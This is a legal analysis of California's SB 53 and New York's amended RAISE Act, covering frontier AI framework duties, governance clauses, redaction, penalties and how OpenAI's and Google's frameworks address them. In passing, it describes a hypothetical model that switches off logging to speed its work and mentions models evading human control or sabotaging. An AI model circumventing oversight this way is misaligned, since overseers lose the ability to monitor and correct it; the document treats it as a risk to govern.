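SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not require a safety and security protocol. Large frontier developers must instead publish a frontier AI framework, which both laws define as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer approaches each of them:

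1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations, meaning safeguards that reduce the risk, based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively internally;
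5. using third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and determining when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer;
8. recognizing critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. setting up internal governance practices to make sure that staff carry out these processes;
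10. assessing and managing the catastrophic risk that comes from using its models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), put the same ten subjects into the amended RAISE Act in the same order, lettered (a) to (j). Most concern tests, safeguards and security. Who decides what to do with a dangerous model comes up mainly in items 4, 9 and 10.

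### The decision to release a model or use it in-house

Item 4 concerns acting on the test results. Suppose a company's threshold under item 2 is the ability to break into a power station's control software without human help, and a new model crosses it. Under item 3, the company adds a monitor that blocks such attempts. Before the company releases the model, somebody reviews under item 4 whether the test was sound and whether the monitor is good enough.

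Item 4 does not specify who carries out this review or what has to happen if it goes badly. A company could address item 4 by describing a process in which an engineer writes the review and the chief executive reads it but may release the model regardless of the findings. A process in which the company decides first and reviews afterwards would not address item 4, because the review has to be "part of the decision".

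Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A paid pilot with a single bank counts as deployment, but providing the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not. The company's own use is not deployment either, so item 4 mentions it separately and applies the review only if that use is extensive.

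Neither law defines "extensively". The number of employees who use a model can be a poor measure, because forty engineers who ask it occasional questions probably matter less than one team that runs it day and night to rewrite the company's security software. Internal use also tends to grow gradually as one team tries a model and others follow, so a company may never make a decision to use it extensively. A company that wanted a meaningful review would have to specify in writing when use becomes extensive.

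Item 4 does not mention the decision to train a model, whereas SB 1047's duties would have started before training. A framework under the newer laws might cover training, but a company can address all ten subjects without explaining who approves or can halt a large training run.

The public may learn afterwards whether a review took place. A large developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but not when it only uses the model internally. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. If the framework requires a committee to review every release, the developer should presumably mention that the committee did so, though not how its members voted. There is much less to report if the framework requires only that "leadership"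 consider the results.

### Risk from a company's own use of its models

Unlike item 4, item 10 covers all internal use, extensive or not, and continues to apply after the company decides to begin that use. For example, a company might let a model maintain its servers. If the model switches off the logs because the logging software slows its work, it has circumvented an oversight mechanism, even if no customer has ever used the model.

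Both RAISE and SB 53 require the framework to cover models a company uses only internally (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A developer can use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it, and a law that applied only to product releases would not cover that use.

Managing this kind of risk depends partly on someone having the authority to take a useful tool away from colleagues who depend on it, possibly including the executives. Item 10 requires the company to describe how it assesses and manages the risk, but not to give anyone that authority. A statement that the head of each team monitors the team's own use would count as such a description.

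Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under this duty alone, a company could avoid sending summaries by making no assessments. Item 10 makes that harder because the company must publish how it assesses the risk and then do what it published.

In California, the developer can specify another reasonable schedule for the summaries and inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the state office has to agree to the change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that companies consider negotiating for less frequent summaries. Both laws exempt the assessments from public records requests, so the public can read how a company says it handles internal use but not what the company found.

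### What the internal governance clause requires

Item 9 reads, in full, "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". It does not mention an officer, a committee, a reporting line or the board of directors. Neither law defines "internal governance practices", so a reader has to rely on the ordinary meaning.

"Practices" is a loose word that covers a standing committee and, on an ordinary reading, a weekly meeting or a form that two managers have to sign. "Ensure" is much stronger, since it suggests that the practices should be able to make people follow the framework. The clause does not specify how a company would know whether they can.

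"These processes" presumably means everything else on the list. A company could argue that the words refer back only to items 1 to 8, which would leave the risk from internal use without any governance requirement. That reading seems strained, because the order of the list has no obvious significance. The words do limit the clause to practices that ensure staff carry out the framework, so a company need not explain who appoints the chief executive or how it weighs safety against revenue, unless the framework deals with those matters.

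SB 53's section on employees requires large developers to share anonymous reports of danger with "officers and directors" at least once a quarter. Item 9 mentions neither group, and since the Legislature named both elsewhere in the same law, the omission looks deliberate.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the protocol in the original RAISE Act as "less prescriptive about governance and mitigation practices" than the framework that replaced it. This is right about coverage, because the older protocol had no item on governance in general, third-party assessors or reviews before release. But the protocol had to designate a senior person responsible for compliance. The framework has to discuss more aspects of governance, but it can do so without committing the company to any particular one.

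### Whether a company could write that it has no governance practices

Item 9 seems to assume that some practices exist, but it does not expressly require companies to have any. If a company's framework addressed the other nine subjects at length and then stated, truthfully, "We have not instituted internal governance practices," the company would say that the law requires a description and that it has given one.

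Item 5 offers some support for the argument that a company may answer "none" to item 9. Companies must describe how they approach using third parties, but neither law requires them to hire any, and the transparency report has to state only "the extent to which" outside evaluators were involved, which could be zero. If "we do not use third parties" is an acceptable answer to item 5, the company could argue that "none" is an acceptable answer to item 9, which has the same grammar. It could add that the Legislature's stated intent was to create more transparency, and that openly answering "none" serves that intent.

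The other side has better arguments. A framework is by definition a set of technical *and organizational* protocols, so a document with no organizational part arguably isn't a framework. The company must also implement the framework, which is hard if nobody is in charge of any of it. The findings in SB 53 state that not all developers provide reporting that is "consistent and sufficient", and under section 5(b) courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

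S8828 has no liberal-construction clause. But New York requires a company to describe how it "handles" instituting governance practices, and a company that has instituted none is not handling this in the ordinary sense of the word.

A company that wrote only "none" would therefore probably fail to comply in both states. It could fix this with a single sentence, such as "The chief executive is responsible for implementing this framework." That describes a minimal governance practice, and almost any company could write it truthfully. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue is also unlikely to announce that it has no governance. The practical question is how little a company can write, and the two states word that requirement differently.

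### "Approaches" in California and "handles" in New York

New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, not just how it "approaches" it. This wording came out of the negotiations in December 2025. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul first proposed a text nearly identical to SB 53, and that the two sides agreed on the new words later. The article lists them among the ways the deal strengthened the requirements for safety plans. Senator Gounardes's side evidently valued the words, since the New York State Senate used both terms in its announcement of the signing.

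Lawyers who advise companies have mostly treated the two requirements as the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks identical, although its summary of the New York law uses the word "handles". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes the framework requirements as "copied" from California. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of remaining differences includes whistleblowers, incident deadlines and penalties, but not this one. None of the three discusses what "in detail" might add.

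The difference between "approach" in California's law and "handle" in New York's may be underrated. An approach can be a general attitude or plan, as in "we approach governance by assigning clear responsibility for safety", whereas how a company handles something is what it actually does. Courts also tend to assume that legislators who copy a text and change a few words meant something by the change. A New York judge who compared the two statutes would have good reason to expect more from a New York framework.

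It is hard to say how much more the words "in detail" require, because detail is a matter of degree and a company can be detailed about the wrong things. It could list the dates of every committee meeting but omit whether the committee can stop a release. SB 1047 would have required rules that a third party could check, which was a better test for this purpose. Neither of the newer laws has an equivalent, and "in detail" replaces only part of it.

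The New York wording may still affect what people in California read. A company publishes its framework on its website and would normally prefer one document for both states, which Cooley considers feasible. A single document would have to satisfy the stricter text.

### New York's power to explain the wording

New York's Department of Financial Services could settle some of this. Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act authorizes an office within the department to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act, and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine contrast this with California, where no agency has such broad power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

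The office could probably use section 1429 to specify what a detailed account of governance contains, such as which post approves a release and whether anyone can block it. It would have more trouble requiring a company to create such a post, because the section mentions reporting and publication, and a rule prescribing a structure would go beyond implementing a duty to describe one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) says that the act gives the department authority over developers' "risk governance program". That phrase does not appear in the act, and it suggests a wider power than the text clearly grants.

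The May 2026 guidance in that article's title concerns cybersecurity, not the content of frameworks. A National Law Review guide, written after the registration portal opened in November, cites the department's guidance on registration and filing dates (internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter) but mentions no guidance or rule on how detailed a framework must be. Infobae reports that the department has repeated the statute's requirement of a yearly review.

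The office is also new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports the appointment of the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Companies may well have to write their first New York frameworks before the office explains what "in detail" means.

### Updating the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the review leads to no changes, the company does not have to publish anything about it, so a reader who sees the same framework two years in a row cannot tell from the text how carefully the company reviewed it.

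If the company makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law defines "material". Abolishing a committee that reviews releases would surely count, while reducing it from six members to five might not.

The laws also do not say what makes a justification adequate, so a company could drop a safeguard and give as its justification that competitors have released similar models without it. But both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that dropped a test to save money but cited new scientific evidence as the reason would risk breaking this rule.

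It is unclear which version of the framework binds a company during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a framework gives the head of risk a veto, and the company removes the veto on March 1, releases a model over her objection on March 5, and publishes the new framework on March 28. If the Attorney General argued that the published version still applied on March 5, the company would probably have the better case, provided it had changed the document before the release. Both laws define a framework as documented protocols, not published ones, and allowing 30 days for publication would make little sense if a change had no effect until then.

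Item 6 might reduce this problem. The framework has to describe how the company approaches updating it, so a company could promise to publish changes before they take effect, or to get the board's approval first. It would then have to keep that promise. If it wrote only that it "updates the framework as needed", the statutory rules would be the only limit on changes.

### What a company can redact

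Both laws have the same redaction rules. A company may remove information from its published framework where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

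These grounds suit technical material better than governance. A company could properly remove the details of an alarm that detects attempts to steal its weights, because a thief could use them. It would struggle to justify withholding the fact that the chief executive makes the final decision on releases. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and few competitors would profit from learning who attends a meeting.

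The newer laws, unlike the original RAISE Act, do not expressly allow redactions to protect employees' privacy. But item 9 does not require names, so a company can use job titles instead and have no names to redact.

A company can keep governance rules from the public more easily by leaving them out of the framework than by redacting them. A redaction leaves a visible gap that the company must explain. If it instead keeps its more specific rules in an internal manual and never makes them part of the framework, it has nothing to explain. Under California's wording this will often be lawful. In New York, somebody could object that the published description lacks detail, and allowing that objection may be the main practical use of the state's requirement for detail.

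### Two governance passages compared

Both of the following passages are invented. The first is about as short as a company could hope to make it:

> Our leadership team is committed to developing frontier models responsibly. It oversees this framework's implementation and considers safety information when making important decisions.

The second is fuller:

> The chief executive decides whether to release a frontier model and whether to let more than 100 employees use it. Before each decision, the head of risk, who does not work for the product division, reviews the test results and safeguards, then writes a recommendation. If the head of risk objects, the model stays on hold until the board's safety committee votes. Once employees are using a model, the security team reads its activity logs every week and can suspend its access to any company system. Every six months, the internal audit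 team checks whether staff have followed this framework and reports to the safety committee.

The short passage would probably satisfy item 9 in California. It assigns an identified group of people to oversee the framework, which is an approach to governance, though a minimal one. The Attorney General could object that nothing in the passage would "ensure" implementation, and could cite the legislative finding that the public needs "standardized, and objective" reporting. The company would reply, with some merit, that section 22757.12(a) does not set a minimum level of detail.

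The short passage does not address items 4 and 10 well. "Important decisions" may or may not include a decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the passage does not mention risks that arise once employees are using the model. A company could make up for these gaps by covering the subjects elsewhere in its framework.

The short passage should fail under New York's law because a reader cannot tell who belongs to the leadership team, what its oversight consists of, or what happens when an employee skips a test. Even if the company's arrangements really are this informal, it could describe them in detail, for instance by writing that the chief executive and two founders discuss each release by telephone and keep no minutes.

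The long passage should satisfy both laws on all three items. It covers the decision to release a model, sets a point at which internal use becomes extensive, provides for monitoring after that point, and assigns a separate team to check whether staff follow the rules. "In detail" cannot reasonably mean that a company must answer every possible question, such as who sits on the safety committee or whether a tied vote blocks the release.

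Suppose the company replaces the third sentence with "The chief executive may release the model over the head of risk's objection." The passage is just as detailed and still satisfies both laws, even though the company has removed the only provision that could have stopped a release. Both statutes require a company to describe the governance it has, and an accurate description of weak governance meets that requirement.

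However, this change would be a material modification, so the company would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and anyone who had kept the old version could see what had been removed. A company with the short passage could take the same power away from its head of risk without changing its framework.

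## What companies have published about their own governance

SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own governance practices, so readers have to consult a company's framework to learn what it has committed to. Two of the largest developers each publish two documents that look like a framework, and finding the right one takes some care.

### Which document answers SB 53

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework and announced that it would use the document to comply with the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safeguards for increasingly capable models first published in 2023, as "our voluntary safety policy". The two documents are easy to confuse, and Anthropic lists both on a web page about its voluntary commitments, although the law requires it to publish the framework.

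The announcement summarizes how the compliance framework addresses cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by a model and loss of control. It also covers the framework's tiers for evaluating models, protection of model weights and response to incidents. It does not mention who decides on a release, but the law does not require that information to be in an announcement.

OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that, under California's act, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". It is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework*, a policy from April 2025, remains in use. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May, it called the older one "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, which includes practices that go beyond the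 law.

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17 without identifying it as an SB 53 framework. The document's only reference to SB 53 is a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, notes that Google does not appear to have a separate compliance document and tentatively welcomes this. If the researcher is right, the Frontier Safety Framework is presumably the text that Google must follow under California law. Google could clarify this in one sentence, as OpenAI did.

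It is reasonable for a company to keep two documents, because it can try out strict new practices in its voluntary policy without breaking the law each time one fails. But it can also put its impressive promises in the voluntary policy and only modest ones in the binding framework, so a reader who finds the voluntary policy first may overestimate what the company is legally bound to do.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published safety policies too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organization METR, lists all four among nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs further safeguards. These policies may not be the documents the four companies use to comply with SB 53, since a company's compliance framework can be separate from its general safety policy.

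### The governance passages at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's framework has a section of about 130 words on responsibility for risk management. According to its opening, two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, "maintain internal governance structures and practices" to ensure that staff carry out the framework. This nearly restates the law. The section's two examples of such practices are managing risks throughout a model's life and conducting legal and compliance reviews of whether the people who manage risk are following the framework.

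The section then makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, the American company, responsible for complying with SB 53. That adds very little, because the law already holds the developer responsible. The section is more specific about Europe, where the Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks.

Google's equivalent section is 57 words long. Google writes that its governance structure is "well-established and comprehensive", that it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and that it has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. According to the document's list of changes, version 3.1 added this description. The GovAI researcher thinks the update improved the framework overall but calls the new section thin.

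Both companies also discuss governance elsewhere in their documents, so the table draws on the full texts. OpenAI entries come from the Frontier Governance Framework unless marked "PF" (Preparedness Framework).

| Question | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The company's leadership, which approves or rejects recommendations on safeguards (PF) | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
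| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, and outside experts "as available and appropriate" | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
| Is one named role responsible? | No; the responsible party is a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC | No |
| What reaches the board? | Material changes to the framework; a board committee also oversees leadership's decisions on safeguards (PF) | No mention of the board; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
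| How can staff object? | They can escalate possible safety incidents; no stated procedure for objecting to a release | Through "escalation procedures", with no details |
| Who can override whom? | Leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations (PF) | Not stated |

The row on staff objections covers only these documents, so a company can have the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires without describing it in its framework.

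Three of OpenAI's six entries depend on the Preparedness Framework, and it is unclear whether the law requires OpenAI to follow the relevant part of it. The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's binding document under SB 53, cites an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for "additional detail about our deployment governance". If that citation makes the appendix part of the SB 53 framework, OpenAI must follow the appendix by law. Otherwise, the Frontier Governance Framework contains no clear account of who approves a release.

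OpenAI's statements support reading the two documents either together or separately. The company writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", which suggests that a reader should treat them as a unit. But it also writes that the Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond the legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently, which suggests that it wants to keep the two separate. OpenAI would probably prefer the first reading if a regulator called its governance section too thin, and the second if a regulator accused it of ignoring the appendix, but it would be hard to maintain both.

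### A dangerous test result at OpenAI

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that people with only a basic background in biology can use it to make a known pathogen, which they could not do with older tools. Engineers add a filter that blocks most dangerous answers, but testers still sometimes get past it. The safety staff want to delay the release, but the product team wants to go ahead.

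Under OpenAI's framework, the process starts before release, when the company runs tests with warning levels it has set in advance. A score above a warning level indicates that the model may have reached a new risk tier but does not prove it. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and makes "a holistic judgment". The result in this example matches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons.

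OpenAI commits to tailoring safeguards to a model's capabilities and planned release, rather than attaching particular safeguards to that tier. Its firm rule is that it will not deploy a model if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently. The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing the tiers and including "appropriate safety margins", but gives no number or test for what is acceptable.

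So someone has to judge whether a filter that testers sometimes get past is good enough. The framework states that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved" for internal use and may be deployed, but it doesn't name who approves it. The Preparedness Framework assigns that decision to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

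If the advisory group recommends waiting, leadership can still release the model, provided it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI must document a justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The group's recommendations are supposed to inform this justification, so an investigator who obtained both could see how leadership answered the objection. OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments when it launches a model, but it doesn't promise to publish disagreements. Releasing the model over the group's objection would be consistent with both documents only if OpenAI had documented a justification.

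OpenAI covers in-house use less completely. It writes that its processes cover models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53's item on internal use is broader because it also covers other risks. The Preparedness Framework goes further for the most dangerous models. It requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI keeps this framework partly for practices the law does not require.

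### The same result at Google

Google's steps are more formal. Before the first external release of a new model, Google assesses it against "tracked" capability levels, which mark capabilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm, and "critical" levels, which mark those that could lead to severe harm. Staff must write a safety case for a model at a critical level, but not for one at only a tracked level. A safety case is an argument, which others can assess, that the risk is now acceptable.

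Whoever classifies the biology result therefore also decides how much the company has to prove. The GovAI researcher points out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. A pathogen that might kill a few hundred people could plausibly count as either.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to get a warning before a model reaches them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This can be sensible when the alert comes too early to be of much use, but it makes the alert a weaker safeguard because the company can respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

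Next, engineers build and test safeguards, and staff assess the risk that remains. The staff may consider how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models can already do. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

That argument is correct about a single release, because a criminal who can use the rival's model gains little from a second one. But every company can make the same argument, so one careless release gives all the others a reason to lower their standards, and each can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing to the risk.

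As a final step before Google releases a model at one of these levels, "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable. This phrase occurs five times in the document, but the glossary does not define it. The function could be a committee that includes people from outside the product team, or the executive who wants to launch the model. In the example, Google's safety staff presumably have some way to escalate their objection, but a reader cannot tell who would hear it or whether that person could block the release.

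The framework gives more detail about in-house use. For weapons risks, Google requires the residual risk from deployment to be acceptable before an external release, but not before internal use. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff. But if a model has reached a capability level for speeding up AI research or evading human control, the governance function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments", such as using the model to automate research or build the company's security systems.

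Google decides which in-house uses need a review by how dangerous the task is. This is one way to settle a point that SB 53 leaves open, but it doesn't quite match the law's wording, which refers to extensive use. If every employee used a model to write email, the use would be extensive but not high-risk in Google's sense.

Google discloses more about when it needs a decision, and OpenAI discloses more about who makes it. New York's stricter wording may expose both gaps from January 2027. Google would have difficulty arguing that "the appropriate governance function" describes in detail how it handles a release decision. OpenAI would have a better case than Google if it could count its Preparedness Framework toward the requirement.

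### How outside reviewers have graded the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) produced the most detailed grading of companies' safety frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, an organization that studies how AI companies manage risk, and scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see how they reached each score.

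Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The grades date from December 2025, before OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Google's version 3.1, and they do not measure compliance with SB 53.

The scores are very low, but the criteria are demanding. They come from an earlier proposal, led by Siméon Campos, that drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos is also one of the graders. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. A company could score zero on several criteria and still comply fully with SB 53, which does not require, for example, a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

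Comparing the companies with each other avoids some of this difficulty. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The answer was 54% overall, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance:

| Area | Matching the best company on each criterion | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
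| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

For most of the governance practices on the list, at least one AI company had already published something fairly good. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI do not exist yet. If so, a company cannot easily excuse a thin governance section by saying that nobody knows what to write. It may have other reasons for keeping the section thin, such as not wanting to bind itself.

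They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The newer documents from OpenAI and Google have many of the same features, although none of the works discussed here grades them on this scale.

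### Who chose to name a senior person

No law in force requires a company to make a senior person responsible for its framework, and few companies seem to have done so voluntarily. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, for which it scored 75%, compared with a median of zero. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully.

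An executive risk officer is a stricter standard than the one in SB 1047, which would have accepted almost any senior employee as the responsible person. The 2026 documents from OpenAI and Google don't name either.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not make any one person responsible for compliance. It lists the people who may propose changes to it, including the Head of Preparedness, the Head of Safety Systems, the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel. OpenAI could have met SB 1047's designation duty by adding a sentence that gave one of them that responsibility. The legal department oversees the amendment process, and the board's Safety and Security Committee sees material changes, but the framework does not require the committee to approve them.

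In a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer and to letting staff anonymously notify that officer of suspected breaches of the policy. Anthropic has since replaced that version. In a later version, it describes the aims of its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy.

These commitments are in Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 53 does not stop the company from abolishing the post of Responsible Scaling Officer unless its compliance framework also promises to keep it. Anthropic argued in its announcement that the law ensures companies cannot quietly abandon their safety commitments. That is fair for commitments in the SB 53 framework, but not for everything in a voluntary policy. The voluntary policy still has some legal weight because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic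 risk, so Anthropic could not safely claim to have a Responsible Scaling Officer after abolishing the post.

### Evidence that the practices exist

All of these comparisons concern what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company actually does. They also did not assess the quality of the commitments, only whether they were present.

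A company's published description can make its governance look worse or better than it is. Google may have an elaborate system of committees that its 57 words on governance don't mention. Another company could describe in detail a safety committee that never meets.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that Anthropic has released the internal policy under which staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is better evidence than a statement that a reporting process exists, because employees can read the procedure and complain if the company does not follow it. However, it is not evidence that anyone has used the procedure or that a report has ever changed a decision.

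OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Outsiders can compare that claim with the reports OpenAI publishes when it launches its models. They would find it much harder to check whether leadership has ever rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, because the framework does not require OpenAI to publish that advice.

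## Penalties for breaking one's own framework

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework is breaking the law, and the state's Attorney General can sue. However, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework.

It is easy to miss this in California's law. The official summary at the front of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions only a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The binding text adds "comply with", and section 22757.15 sets a penalty for a large developer that does any of the following:

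1. fails to publish, or send to the state, a compliant document that the law requires;
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement of the kind the law prohibits;
3. fails to report a critical safety incident;
4. "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

Under the fourth ground for penalties, a company that publishes an accurate framework can still owe a penalty if it later fails to follow it. A law that required only disclosure would include just the first three.

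Section 1427 of New York's amended RAISE Act lists the same four items, so New York also penalizes a company for breaching its own framework.

Both lists cover only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but neither section sets a penalty if it fails to. Both lists also omit the yearly review of the framework, so a company that skipped it would risk a penalty mainly if it had promised a review in its own framework.

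Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty in California, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A watchdog group that spots a breach can report it to the state or the press. New York also has a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of unpaid fees, for developers that fail to register or to correct false information in their registration. This penalty applies whether or not they follow their frameworks.

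### The size of the penalties

For a first violation, the main penalty in California's SB 1047 would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For any later violation, it would have been up to 30%. That cost was based on average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that trained cheaply in its own data center would not have faced a smaller penalty.

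The table shows how each text applies to a model that cost just over $100 million in computing to train, the minimum for SB 1047 to cover most models.

| Text | Maximum penalty | Must the violation cause harm? | First violation | Each later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Yes, or pose an imminent danger to public safety | $10 million | $30 million |
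| Original RAISE Act | Fixed amounts | No | $10 million | $30 million |
| SB 53 | Fixed amount | No | $1 million | $1 million |
| Amended RAISE Act | Fixed amounts | No | $1 million | $3 million |

For a $1 billion training run, SB 1047's limits would have risen to $100 million and $300 million, while those in the other three texts would not have changed. The newer penalties are also small compared with the revenue of the companies they cover. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

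SB 1047 looks much tougher on these figures, but its penalties depended on harm, as the third column shows. A company that skipped a promised test but caused no harm would have owed no penalty under SB 1047, whereas it could owe $1 million under SB 53. A violation that injured one person or damaged some property would have been enough for a penalty under SB 1047, even if the harm was not a critical harm.

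If a company broke its own release rule for three models that each cost just over $100 million to train, and nobody was hurt or in imminent danger, the maximum total penalty would be $3 million under SB 53 and $7 million under the amended RAISE Act ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two). SB 1047 would have imposed no penalty in that case, but its maximum would have been $70 million if each violation had injured someone.

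These totals assume one violation per model, but neither of the newer laws defines a single violation. A company that skips five promised tests before one release may have committed one violation or five. The maximum penalty is therefore $1 million or $5 million in California, and $1 million or $13 million in New York. Both laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court could order far less for a harmless one.

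SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) without proving harm. A court could have ordered the company to run the missing test, or to withdraw the model until it had. Such an order would worry many companies more than a $1 million penalty. SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, but it keeps remedies under other laws, so California may be able to get an injunction that way.

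### False and misleading statements

Both newer laws prohibit any frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. They also prohibit large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

The rule also covers statements outside the documents that the laws require. If a chief executive tells a podcast host that the company's safety committee approves every release when it doesn't, she has probably made a prohibited statement on the company's behalf. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, such as getting the date of a committee meeting wrong.

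A company has a defense if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If the chief executive had relied on the committee's secretary, who mistakenly told her that morning that the committee had approved every release so far, her statement would be honest and, most likely, reasonable. If she had assumed this without asking anyone, she might have been just as honest, but the defense would probably fail.

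The defense covers only statements. A company that skips a test because it honestly misread its framework has still failed to comply, although a court might treat the violation as less severe.

SB 1047's narrower rule would have prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the safety and security protocol only if they also violated another provision of state law, so it would have outlawed few statements that were not already unlawful.

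### A release without the committee's approval

Suppose a framework requires the safety committee to approve every frontier model before release. The engineers finish a model, run all the tests, and get good results. The chief executive releases the model on Tuesday, although the committee can't meet until Thursday.

Suppose a company's framework requires a committee to approve each model before release, and the company releases a model that tested well without holding the vote. The company has failed to comply with its framework, and California and New York can each seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Neither state needs to show that the model is dangerous or that the committee would have rejected it. The good test results could only help the company argue that the violation was minor.

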